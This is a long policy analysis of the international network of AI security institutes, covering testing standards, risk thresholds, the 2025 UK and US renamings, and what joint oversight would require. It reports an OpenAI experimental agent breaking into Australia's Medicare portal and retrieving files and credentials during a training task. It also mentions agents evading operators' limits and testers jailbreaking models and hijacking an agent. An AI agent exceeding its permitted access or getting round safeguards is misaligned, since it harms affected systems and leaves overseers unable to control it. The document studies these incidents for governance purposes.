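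An agreed standard is still voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. The EU also encourages companies to follow standards without requiring them to. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards to support the AI Act, and a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A company can try to comply in another way, but then it has to prove that its method is good enough.

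ISO says a standard usually takes about three years to go from proposal to publication, and committees typically revise their standards every five years. A method for testing AI could be obsolete before ISO finished standardising it. The Network took only five months to expand its consensus points into a longer document, though it had far fewer parties to satisfy and wrote only recommendations. ISO and the IEC also charge for most of their standards, whereas the Network's text is free to read.

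Fort proposed three ways for the institutes to contribute. In the first, the governments that signed the Seoul declaration would use the Network to set common standards for themselves. In the second, the United States would negotiate standards with China, perhaps together with the other signatories. In the third, the institutes would advise their national representatives on the ISO/IEC committee. She rated each on how quickly it could respond to changes in AI, how widely other countries would accept the results, and how much technical expertise it could draw on.

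| Who would agree on the standard | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories, through the Network | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| ISO/IEC committee, with the institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

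Fort thought the three approaches could work together. The Network might write a standard quickly among its members and later submit it to ISO and the IEC for wider approval. If the members made their standard compulsory at home, other countries might copy it. But most institutes would need new mandates and more staff, because their governments had not set them up to write standards.

The members have come closest to the first approach. They have worked quickly and relied on their own experts, as Fort expected, but have issued guidance rather than a standard. Their announcements mention no plan to submit the text to ISO and the IEC, and no law, procurement rule or formal standard that refers to it. This is weak evidence that no such reference exists, because the text has been public only since July 2026 and someone could have cited it without the members announcing it.

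The clearest legal connection is a footnote in the Network's best-practice document that cites the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to be valid both within the test and outside it. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the code, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. A developer could use the Network's document to plan an evaluation that meets the code's conditions, and the AI Office, which belongs to the Network and enforces the Act, might accept this as good practice. The Network's advice would then influence how the law works in Europe even if no law mentioned it.

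NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. If officials used NIST AI 800-2 for these evaluations, companies that wanted federal contracts would have a reason to follow practices very similar to the Network's. But CAISI is the only Network member covered by the agreement, and the others have no say in American procurement.

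### Measuring a risk and accepting it

Even with a complete standard for testing, governments would still have to decide what to do with the results. In the Canadian institute's example, the second model gave 87 correct answers, which puts its range at about 79% to 92% by the same statistical method that gives the first model a range of 74% to 89%. Suppose the test measures dangerous knowledge and two governments both want to restrict models that score above 85%.

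Read literally, the rule restricts only the second model, although the test can't show that it has more knowledge than the first. A cautious government might restrict both because neither developer has shown that its model is under the limit, while a permissive one might restrict neither because nobody has shown that either model is over it. The two governments can agree on the questions, scores and ranges. They disagree about whether it is worse to hold back a harmless model or to release a dangerous one, and more joint testing wouldn't settle that. They might also disagree about the 85% figure.

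The Singapore AI Safety Institute acknowledges part of this problem, "the absence of a universal standard" for deciding whether an application passes. It suggests that evaluators identify failures that nobody should tolerate, and otherwise compare an application with its earlier versions, similar products or human performance. This advice is practical for a company about to launch a chatbot, but it works less well for the risk of mass harm. Governments would first have to agree on which failures are intolerable, and a model that is no worse than last year's is still dangerous if last year's was.

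In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to identify thresholds for severe risk. Their examples of what might count as severe included meaningful help to people seeking chemical or biological weapons and a model's ability to evade human oversight. They wanted proposals in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The closing statement of the Paris summit contained no such thresholds, and neither do the consensus points or the best-practice document that the Network published in 2026. Fort thought thresholds were a suitable subject for the Seoul signatories because they held similar values and might tolerate similar amounts of risk. Other advisers wanted to keep the Network out of such decisions. In practice the members have done what those advisers wanted, though perhaps not deliberately.

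Companies have gone further than governments. Several of the sixteen that made promises in Seoul, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies that set thresholds for their own models. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them.

The EU has put one threshold into law. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer takes on additional duties, including assessing the model. The threshold does not limit how dangerous a model may be. Under the Code of Practice, developers are expected to define and justify their own levels of acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge their choices, a power over thresholds that the other nine members lack.

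## What did the changes of 2025 in London and Washington alter?

In 2025 the British and American governments redefined their institutes, and the Network dropped the word "safety" from its name. The members reached their agreements on testing soon afterwards. The American change had the largest effect, because it gave the US institute a new purpose abroad.

### Paris and Munich

On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. About sixty governments, including China's, signed its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the UK and the United States refused. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. JD Vance, the US vice president, raised nearly the opposite objection, warning the summit against excessive regulation.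 Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, quote his remark that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

The declaration put no duties on developers, so the refusals didn't affect the institutes' daily work. They were a bigger problem for Belfield's plan, because it relies on ministers at the summits to make the commitments that an agency later checks.

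Three days after the summit closed, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and assess models with the defence ministry's scientists.

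The press release leaves out the danger that people might lose control of advanced AI. But Kyle included it among the institute's subjects in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, and called such a loss "catastrophic". This matters for the growth argument because loss of control is one of the dangers people most often cite when they ask for an international regulator.

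The AI Security Institute gave up less than its new name suggests. Its *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) described tests in four areas: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the safeguards built into models, and models that act on their own. Bias was not among them. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said at the renaming that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on".

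The institute did change how it described itself. Kore and Dhawan, citing press reports, say its website replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped mentions of unequal outcomes. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos objected that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, feared that a whole range of harms would go unaddressed. In *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, TechRadar interpreted the change as meaning less attention to misinformation and wider social effects.

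That reading was only partly right. The AI Security Institute has since published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and features it on its home page. Dropping bias is a real loss to anyone who wants public testing of, say, hiring software. It matters less to supporters of the growth argument, who are mostly concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Kyle's position on regulation was a bigger change. In an earlier statement to the UK Parliament, the government had promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and a stronger role for the institute. Such requirements could have given the institute's tests legal force. In Munich, Kyle didn't repeat the promise, and he assured his audience that the testing was "not a barrier to market access".

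Kyle also told the institute to test models from any country, whether open or closed. He said the government couldn't discuss the results in public but would share them with allies. This is close to the first phase of Belfield's plan. So Kyle kept the cooperation that was supposed to start the process, while moving away from the domestic law that its later steps depend on.

### The American centre's new mandate

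The Biden administration created the American institute to help carry out an October 2023 executive order on AI. In May 2024 the institute defined its subject broadly, as risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. On 3 June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

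US Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). He then said CAISI would make sure AI systems stayed secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), at the Harvard Kennedy School, found this language somewhat contradictory.

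The list of tasks below the quotation is clearer. CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The list no longer included individual rights. In its AI Action Plan, published the next month, the White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risks.

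The word "demonstrable" could have excluded loss of control, which in June 2025 was still largely a theoretical danger, but the exclusion didn't last. The centre's October 2026 incident guidance covers AI agents that get around their operators' limits without being instructed to, according to ExecutiveGov. Under the guidance, developers should shut down such behaviour, confirm that they have contained it before letting the agents resume work, and notify the government.

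Lutnick also gave the centre new tasks. It was to assess the AI systems of American "adversaries", measure how widely other countries use foreign AI, look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system that its maker or others could exploit), and follow the state of international competition. It was also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to work with NIST to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards".

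These instructions make CAISI's position in the Network awkward. The European AI Office, a fellow member, enforces the AI Act, the kind of foreign regulation that American officials complain about. Any common standard would also have to suit nine other governments, most of which have no interest in American dominance. CSIS had expected the Network to serve American interests as a side benefit of cooperation on safety, but Lutnick made serving those interests part of CAISI's job.

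In 2026 NIST also renamed the group of companies, universities and other organisations that advises it on AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the AI Safety Consortium, which had grown to about 280 members, became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST wanted it to encourage innovation, but one of its six new task groups works on bias and the limitations of generative tools, another on risks and impacts, and a third on chemical and biological security. Washington therefore kept bias within the consortium's work after London had ruled it out for its institute, so the names of these bodies are only a limited guide to what they do.

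The centre's latest change of name is evidence of this. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that, for now, the order defines the new term as the same technologies federal law already covered under the old one.

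### The Network drops "safety"

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, and the UK's institute announced the Network's new name on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government attributed the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It did not mention that Washington had just removed ‘safety’ from its own institute's name, although the Network's new name also omits the word.

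In their 2024 mission statement, the members planned research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and made inclusion one of four areas of work. The British announcement describes a shared effort to measure and evaluate capabilities but doesn't mention risks. It justifies the work mainly by the need for public trust, which would help people and businesses adopt AI. It doesn't mention regulation either, but the Network had no regulatory mandate before the announcement.

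The Network's leadership also passed from the American institute, its first chair, to the UK, which became its coordinator. Adam Beaumont, then the interim director of the British institute, said it would concentrate on helping partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". This focus suited the smaller institutes, which could learn from a much larger one. The Network's organiser was now the government that was still increasing its spending on AI testing.

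### What the institutes have done since

Most of the recent details in this comparison come from the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026), AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October) and AP coverage from November.

| | UK institute, 2024 | UK institute, 2026 | US institute, 2024 | US centre, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
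| People | Over 30 technical researchers | About 100 employees | A permanent director | An acting director, who also heads NIST |
| Money | Over £100 million at first | £360 million in government backing, and a further £120 million promised in October | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Access to models | Voluntary, with some tests before release | Voluntary, with earlier access than other foreign governments in at least one case | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary, with a role in the government's own testing framework |
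| Published work | Test results, software and progress reports | Evaluations of American and Chinese models | Joint reports with the UK | Guidance, but no more public reports on how safely models perform |

The British staff figures aren't quite comparable, because the later one seems to cover all employees. The £360 million presumably covers several years, since AP's estimate that the American centre has about one-eighth of the British annual budget implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. Even so, the British institute clearly grew after the government renamed it.

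The British institute also kept its access to models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public, fearing that people would use it to find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The New York Times, and it published its findings within six days of the announcement. The institute has found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. Its testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the latest version of ChatGPT. They report such weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them.

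Kyle had said in Munich that the government couldn't discuss its tests of foreign models publicly, but the institute has since done so. In 2026 it compared the hacking skills of leading open models, including two from Chinese developers, with those of the best closed models. The open models were a few months behind, and the gap was narrower than it had been for most of 2025.

The institute has also made more agreements with other governments. In 2024 it had partnerships with the American and Canadian institutes. In May 2026 ministers signed one with Australia, described in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The two institutes will share information about advanced models, collaborate on best practice in evaluation, and may exchange staff. Such an agreement can be more detailed than the Network's texts because only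 two governments have to trust each other.

Like the British institute, the American centre continued testing models at first, which its mandate still allowed. Its predecessor had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found a way to take control of its ChatGPT agent, a weakness the company then fixed.

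CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models at the end of that month. It compared several DeepSeek models with American ones and found the DeepSeek models less capable, less secure and much easier to turn to harmful purposes. It also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's positions. Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

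Both institutes have tested Chinese models, but for different purposes. The British institute studied how far open models from any country lagged behind closed ones. The American institute compared two national industries on behalf of a department whose job is to promote American industry. Its measurements may be accurate, but a third country would still want to see the detailed records before relying on them.

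AP reports that in April 2026 the government hired a director for the American centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre still issued guidance and helped to produce DualChem, but the network's other members would get little help from American evaluations they could not read.

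The White House has also taken more control. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, says Lutnick invited two White House officials around April 2026 to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House to report to those two officials. One White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told AP that the government might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

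The UK moved its institute closer to the head of government too. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, transferred it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). Parts of the institute's website still place it in the science department. In September the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, the institute's new vice-chair, would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Either government can influence its testing body, but the British institute has kept publishing its results, which makes any interference easier to notice.

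### Did Washington close the path to a regulator?

In July 2025, Carvao called the American change a mark of "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. If he is right, the network has lost the support of the country it most needs if it is to grow into a regulator, since a common rule that didn't apply to American developers would achieve little.

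Lutnick's instructions are the best evidence for this view, because a centre that has to resist foreign regulation can't easily help to build an international regulator. Washington took the instructions seriously, since NIST repeated in February 2026 that CAISI would advocate for American interests in the Network.

But Trump's revocation of the Biden order in January 2025 mattered more than the renaming, which Lutnick announced more than four months later. Belfield had built his plan on the order's duty to report large training runs. When Trump revoked the order, the United States lost the beginning of a domestic regime into which it could have written the institutes' methods.

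Kore and Dhawan make a similar case about the UK, calling the renaming of its institute a "fundamental pivot" towards narrow and immediate security concerns, with no room for the long-term effects of AI. The evidence for this is weaker. Kyle talked about loss of control in the speech announcing the change, and by November 2026 the institute was warning the prime minister about AI that improves itself. The British government did become less interested in binding rules, at least for a time, but it let its institute keep studying the dangers that might justify them.

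### Did a narrower remit keep the Network together?

Others saw continuity. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the American change on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. Kyle and Hogarth said much the same about the British institute, but they were responsible for it and so had an interest in saying so.

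On this view, dropping the word "safety" was a concession that allowed the testing to continue. An administration hostile to the word could have closed the American institute, but kept it inside NIST with its agreements and its main tests. The United States also stayed in the Network. It hosted the December 2025 meeting, supplied the draft behind much of the first best-practice document, and was still a member when the others met in Seoul in July 2026. NIST also claims that CAISI founded the Network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI had that name, and officials who wanted to leave would have been unlikely to claim credit for starting it.

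In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make the centre harder for a later commerce secretary to redefine by press release. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the bill, which supports MacKenzie's point that the centre has backers in Trump's own party.

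The claim that the narrower remit kept the United States in the Network is harder to support. No government has said so, and CAISI had already stayed in the Network's discussions for six months before the Network changed its name. The wording of the members' 2024 mission statement also shows that they were cautious about rules before Trump's return. A different American government might have produced much the same technical documents.

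Even if the bargain was real, it supports only the early steps of the growth argument. The members still compare tests and write guidance, the activities that require the least of a government. American officials can support a common way to run a benchmark and still oppose any common limit on what a model may do. The agreed method might even help them avoid other countries' rules, if they can persuade those countries that good measurement is enough.

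### London and Washington since September 2026

The two governments have since moved further apart. In September Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies and dismissed further controls. He wrote that the "only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He also set up a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend how the federal government should respond to AI, including on security and standards. When AP asked about the testing centre in November, the White House replied with a statement about the new force and "continued U.S. leadership" but did not answer the specific questions.

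The British government has given its institute a larger international role. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that countries urgently needed to agree on guardrails. He relied on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which the institute's directors said they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times.

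Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when the UK hosts its summit in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

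The principle of independent checks comes close to joint oversight, although Burnham didn't say who the experts would be or what would happen to a developer that refused them. At home he was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help. The law he promised concerns the cyber security of essential services, not the testing of AI models.

Two of his other commitments are directly relevant to the growth argument. He offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and said that it would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. This is the first time since the renamings that either government has publicly asked its institute to prepare international standards for other governments to discuss. It fits the AI Security Institute's official mission of informing "governments", in the plural, about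 the risks of advanced AI.

Burnham chose the G20 as the forum for the proposed standards, and his office's announcement does not mention the Network, which the UK coordinates. Eight of the Network's ten members belong to the G20, all except Kenya and Singapore, and the G20 also includes China and India. The United States belongs to both groups, so the standards will still need the agreement of the American government, which told its own centre to guard against foreign regulation.

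## What would joint oversight need that the network lacks?

Burnham wants the G20 to support independent checks on developers, which would amount to joint oversight if several states carried them out together. The Network can't do this. Its members would need a legal right to examine models, permission to share what they find, a staff and budget, and independence from the companies they check. They would also need some protection from changes of government, a wider membership, and a consequence for developers whose models fail. A 2026 case illustrates most of these gaps, because the developer was in one member country and the victim in another.

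### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to use published statistics to find out how much a government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model instead got into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own, according to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

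Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out emails tabled in the Australian parliament that show how slowly news of the breach travelled. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI noticed only when it reviewed old training runs, after its agents had hacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff found the message about 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

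OpenAI had no specific duty to tell Australia sooner. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the legal question has barely been tested.

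The institutes had no duty to tell each other either. An agreement gave the American centre, CAISI, access to OpenAI's major new models before and after release, but this model was never meant for release. If CAISI had known about the breach, it would have been expected to share information only "as appropriate" under the Network's mission statement. A month before the breach, Australia had signed an agreement to exchange information about advanced models, but with the UK rather than the US. Published accounts describe no role for CAISI or the Network. The Australian institute later joined the government's taskforce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

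Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a parliamentary inquiry two reasons for the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his second reason, that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts rather than ministers. An AI safety institute is a technical counterpart. If every member of the Network had named an incident contact and agreed to alert the others, Australia's institute might have heard on the first day instead of the ninth. The members could arrange this without a treaty, but it would not have shortened the 29 days before OpenAI sent the email.

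### A legal right to examine models

Apart from the European AI Office, the institutes see only what companies choose to show them. A right to test each model before its release would help, but it would not have covered the Medicare agent. An overseer would also need to know about models that companies use only internally, and about what they do during training.

Australia plans to create some of these powers. Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator that would enforce standards on every leading AI company that wants to operate in the country. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying the Guardian, lists six duties under consideration. Companies would have to maintain safety controls throughout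 development and use, manage serious risks, report incidents promptly, allow independent assessments of their models, publish their safety frameworks, and respond when the rules change.

None of this is law yet, and the government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. The official review of the breach, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. The government was already preparing AI legislation when it learned of the breach, but the breach gave the plan its urgency, as the financial crisis did for Europe's banking authority. Joint testing doesn't seem to have played a role.

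A national law of this kind gets its force from the country's market. Australia can't send inspectors into a data centre in California, but it can require developers to answer its questions as a condition of doing business in Australia. A developer might give up one medium-sized market rather than comply, but it could hardly give up those of all ten members. The Network could therefore make such laws much stronger by helping its members ask for the same things. Even then, each member would have a separate right of access. Joint oversight would require that one member be able to use its right on behalf of the others and tell them what it found.

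### Permission to share what an institute finds

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Lara Thurnherr of King's College London examined what the two best-connected institutes should pass to the rest of the Network. She saw three benefits in sharing. Members could agree more easily about risks and methods, which would spare companies conflicting demands and make it harder for them to move to the country with the weakest rules. The smaller institutes would trust the British and American ones more. All of the institutes could get more done with limited staff because they would not repeat each other's work.

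She set two main risks against this. The first is that AI companies might stop cooperating if their trade secrets spread too widely, and an institute without legal powers can't make them resume. The second is that leaks could help rival states or criminals. Even leaked safety research could help them, since a method for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities in a test also works for someone who wants to use them. She also mentioned some smaller dangers, including a research "monoculture" in which all the institutes rely on the same method and nobody notices its faults.

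Thurnherr tentatively proposes that an institute ask two questions before sharing information with the Network. The first is whether the information could include a company's secrets, and the second is whether a leak could help others build more capable systems or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information. If either is yes, it should withhold the information for now. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case. She applied this test to fourteen kinds of information.

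| Thurnherr's category | What it contains | Her advice |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and for managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Early research results; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods; results of tests before release, if shared after release; results of later tests | Decide case by case |
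| "High trust" | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; results of tests before release, if shared before release; access to unreleased models; model weights and other company secrets | Don't share with the whole Network; consider sharing with trusted allies |

The Network's work since then has mostly stayed in the first row. Its joint exercises also shared detailed methods, but they relied largely on public benchmarks and models anyone could download, which removed most of the risk. An overseer would need the results in the third row, because a government that wants to stop a dangerous release has to see them beforehand. Thurnherr would withhold these results from most members.

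The Medicare breach doesn't fit neatly into her categories, because she was thinking mainly of attacks on AI companies, where a detailed report might show thieves how to steal a model, rather than attacks by a company's own agent. Her two questions still give a sensible answer. A full report in August would have described a secret model and an unpatched vulnerability in a government server, so CAISI, had it known, should not have sent it to all ten members. It could have told Australia directly and sent the others a short notice without the technical details.

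Thurnherr expected her advice to become outdated quickly. She noted that institutes would have less need to keep companies happy if they could compel companies to provide information. Legal access would therefore also make sharing easier, but information could still leak. To address that risk, Adan and colleagues proposed secure channels like those the Financial Action Task Force helps national financial intelligence units use, and perhaps later a central body to pass information between members. The Network has announced neither.

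### Staff and money

In late 2024 the British and American governments were doing the Network's administrative work and paying for it. The UK has since become the coordinator, so it presumably bears most of the cost. This arrangement is enough for a few meetings and documents a year, but an overseer would need staff who work for all the members, keep records and follow up on problems between meetings. Such staff would be particularly important if the coordinator's own government had something to hide.

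Adan and colleagues suggested that members start with voluntary contributions and later pay according to a formula, perhaps based on the size of their economies. Companies or charities could sponsor particular projects if the Network disclosed the payments. A common fund would also help poorer institutes take part in working groups. Judging by the European Commission's estimate for its aviation agency, the administrative cost need not be high.

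Technical checks would cost far more. The week before Kwon testified, OpenAI said it was spending over US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day searching its records for incidents like the Medicare breach, Information Age reports. The Australian institute has A$29.4 million for four years, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. That budget would cover 41 days of OpenAI's search. No overseer would repeat the whole search, but checking even a small sample would strain most of the institutes.

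### Independence from the companies

Developers control the institutes' access to their models, though they have no direct control over the institutes' budgets, which taxpayers fund. If an institute embarrasses a developer, it may get later or more limited access to that developer's next model, and the developer need not give a reason. There is little public evidence that this has softened any institute's findings, but outsiders would find such softening hard to detect.

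Adan and colleagues wanted to limit companies' influence by admitting them only as observers. Companies could join working groups that need their expertise, such as one on test methods, but not necessarily one that sets the Network's priorities. Members could hear from them mostly through formal consultations, and might admit only companies that had made and kept the safety promises of the earlier summits. These rules are useful for meetings, but they don't help an institute that needs a company's permission to do its work.

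In the Medicare case the government also depended on the company for the facts. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to Services Australia. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company may have learned more in between. Australian investigators could examine their own server for traces of the agent, but they needed OpenAI's records to find out what it had been told to do and whether it had tried the same thing elsewhere. A right to inspect those records would have let the institute check the company's account.

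### Surviving a change of government

An institute that a minister can easily redirect is a poor foundation for joint oversight, because the other members can't count on it to keep checking the developers in its country. A commerce secretary quickly and lawfully redefined the American institute by press release, and a British prime minister moved the British one to another department just as quickly and lawfully.

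The usual remedy is a statute that fixes an agency's tasks and makes its director hard to dismiss. The bill that the House science committee advanced in June 2026 would fix the American centre's tasks. Australia's planned regulator would also be based on legislation, as the European AI Office already is. But an agency protected by law can still become inactive, since a government that dislikes its work can appoint a director who shares its view or leave posts empty.

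The Network itself has even less protection, because it has no treaty and members can leave or stop contributing without notice. Thurnherr anticipated withdrawals when she listed the assumptions that might undermine her proposal. A treaty with a notice period would give the remaining members time to adjust, though they would still find it hard to replace the United States.

### China, India and the size of the club

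China and India both signed the Bletchley Declaration, and neither belongs to the Network. Kenya is the only member that isn't a rich country.

China had no official national institute when the Network began, but other Chinese organisations did similar work. Adan and colleagues named two possible partners: the Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute that runs a widely used evaluation platform, and the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the industry ministry that tests models. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent them abroad. India had announced its own safety institute the month before, based on cooperation between universities and other research bodies. The Network therefore now has a possible counterpart in each country. The obstacle with China is mostly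 political, since American officials have worried about how it might misuse AI. India's absence is harder to explain, because it is on better terms with the members.

A small group can keep secrets more easily and agree on more. Every additional member makes a leak more likely, and some governments protect their computers badly. Tests that concern weapons may involve classified information, which Adan and colleagues thought institutes should share only with countries that already exchange intelligence. Four of the ten members (Australia, Canada, the UK and the US) do so through the Five Eyes alliance. In a large group, members with different priorities may settle for whatever nobody objects to.

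A group of allies can't oversee developers outside it, and some of the strongest models come from China. Rules that bind only the group's companies would give their competitors an advantage, and those companies would tell their governments so. States outside the group might also regard its standards as a way to protect American products. Incidents can harm these states too. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. A country outside the Network would have to rely on the company to notify the right people.

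Different kinds of oversight need different groups of countries, because some require more trust than others. Warning a country that an AI agent has broken into its systems requires little trust and works better when more countries take part, while testing whether a model can help design a weapon requires a great deal of trust. The Bletchley summit set a precedent for varying who takes part by inviting Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. Adan and colleagues proposed that Chinese researchers could work with members on short projects with a fixed end, which would limit the damage if a collaboration failed. Smaller countries might share a regional institute, an idea that also came up at the workshop Ziosi and colleagues organised.

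Australia and the United States were both full members in June 2026, and their membership made no visible difference. Admitting China or India on the same terms would give the Network a better claim to represent the world, but no more power to warn or protect its members.

### What happens when a model fails?

Outside the EU, no action is currently required when a model falls short. The Network has not set a standard that models must meet and has no procedure for deciding that a model has failed. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI itself is not expected to face any consequences for the Medicare breach.

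Under the penalties in several of the plans for a regulator, states would halt development of the model, refuse to buy it, or cut off the supply of chips. The members could begin with something milder, such as agreeing to tell each other whenever an institute finds a serious danger and to publish the finding if the developer does not act on it by a certain date. The Basel Committee has put pressure on governments in this way without being able to punish them. Published findings might also get the attention of customers and insurers.

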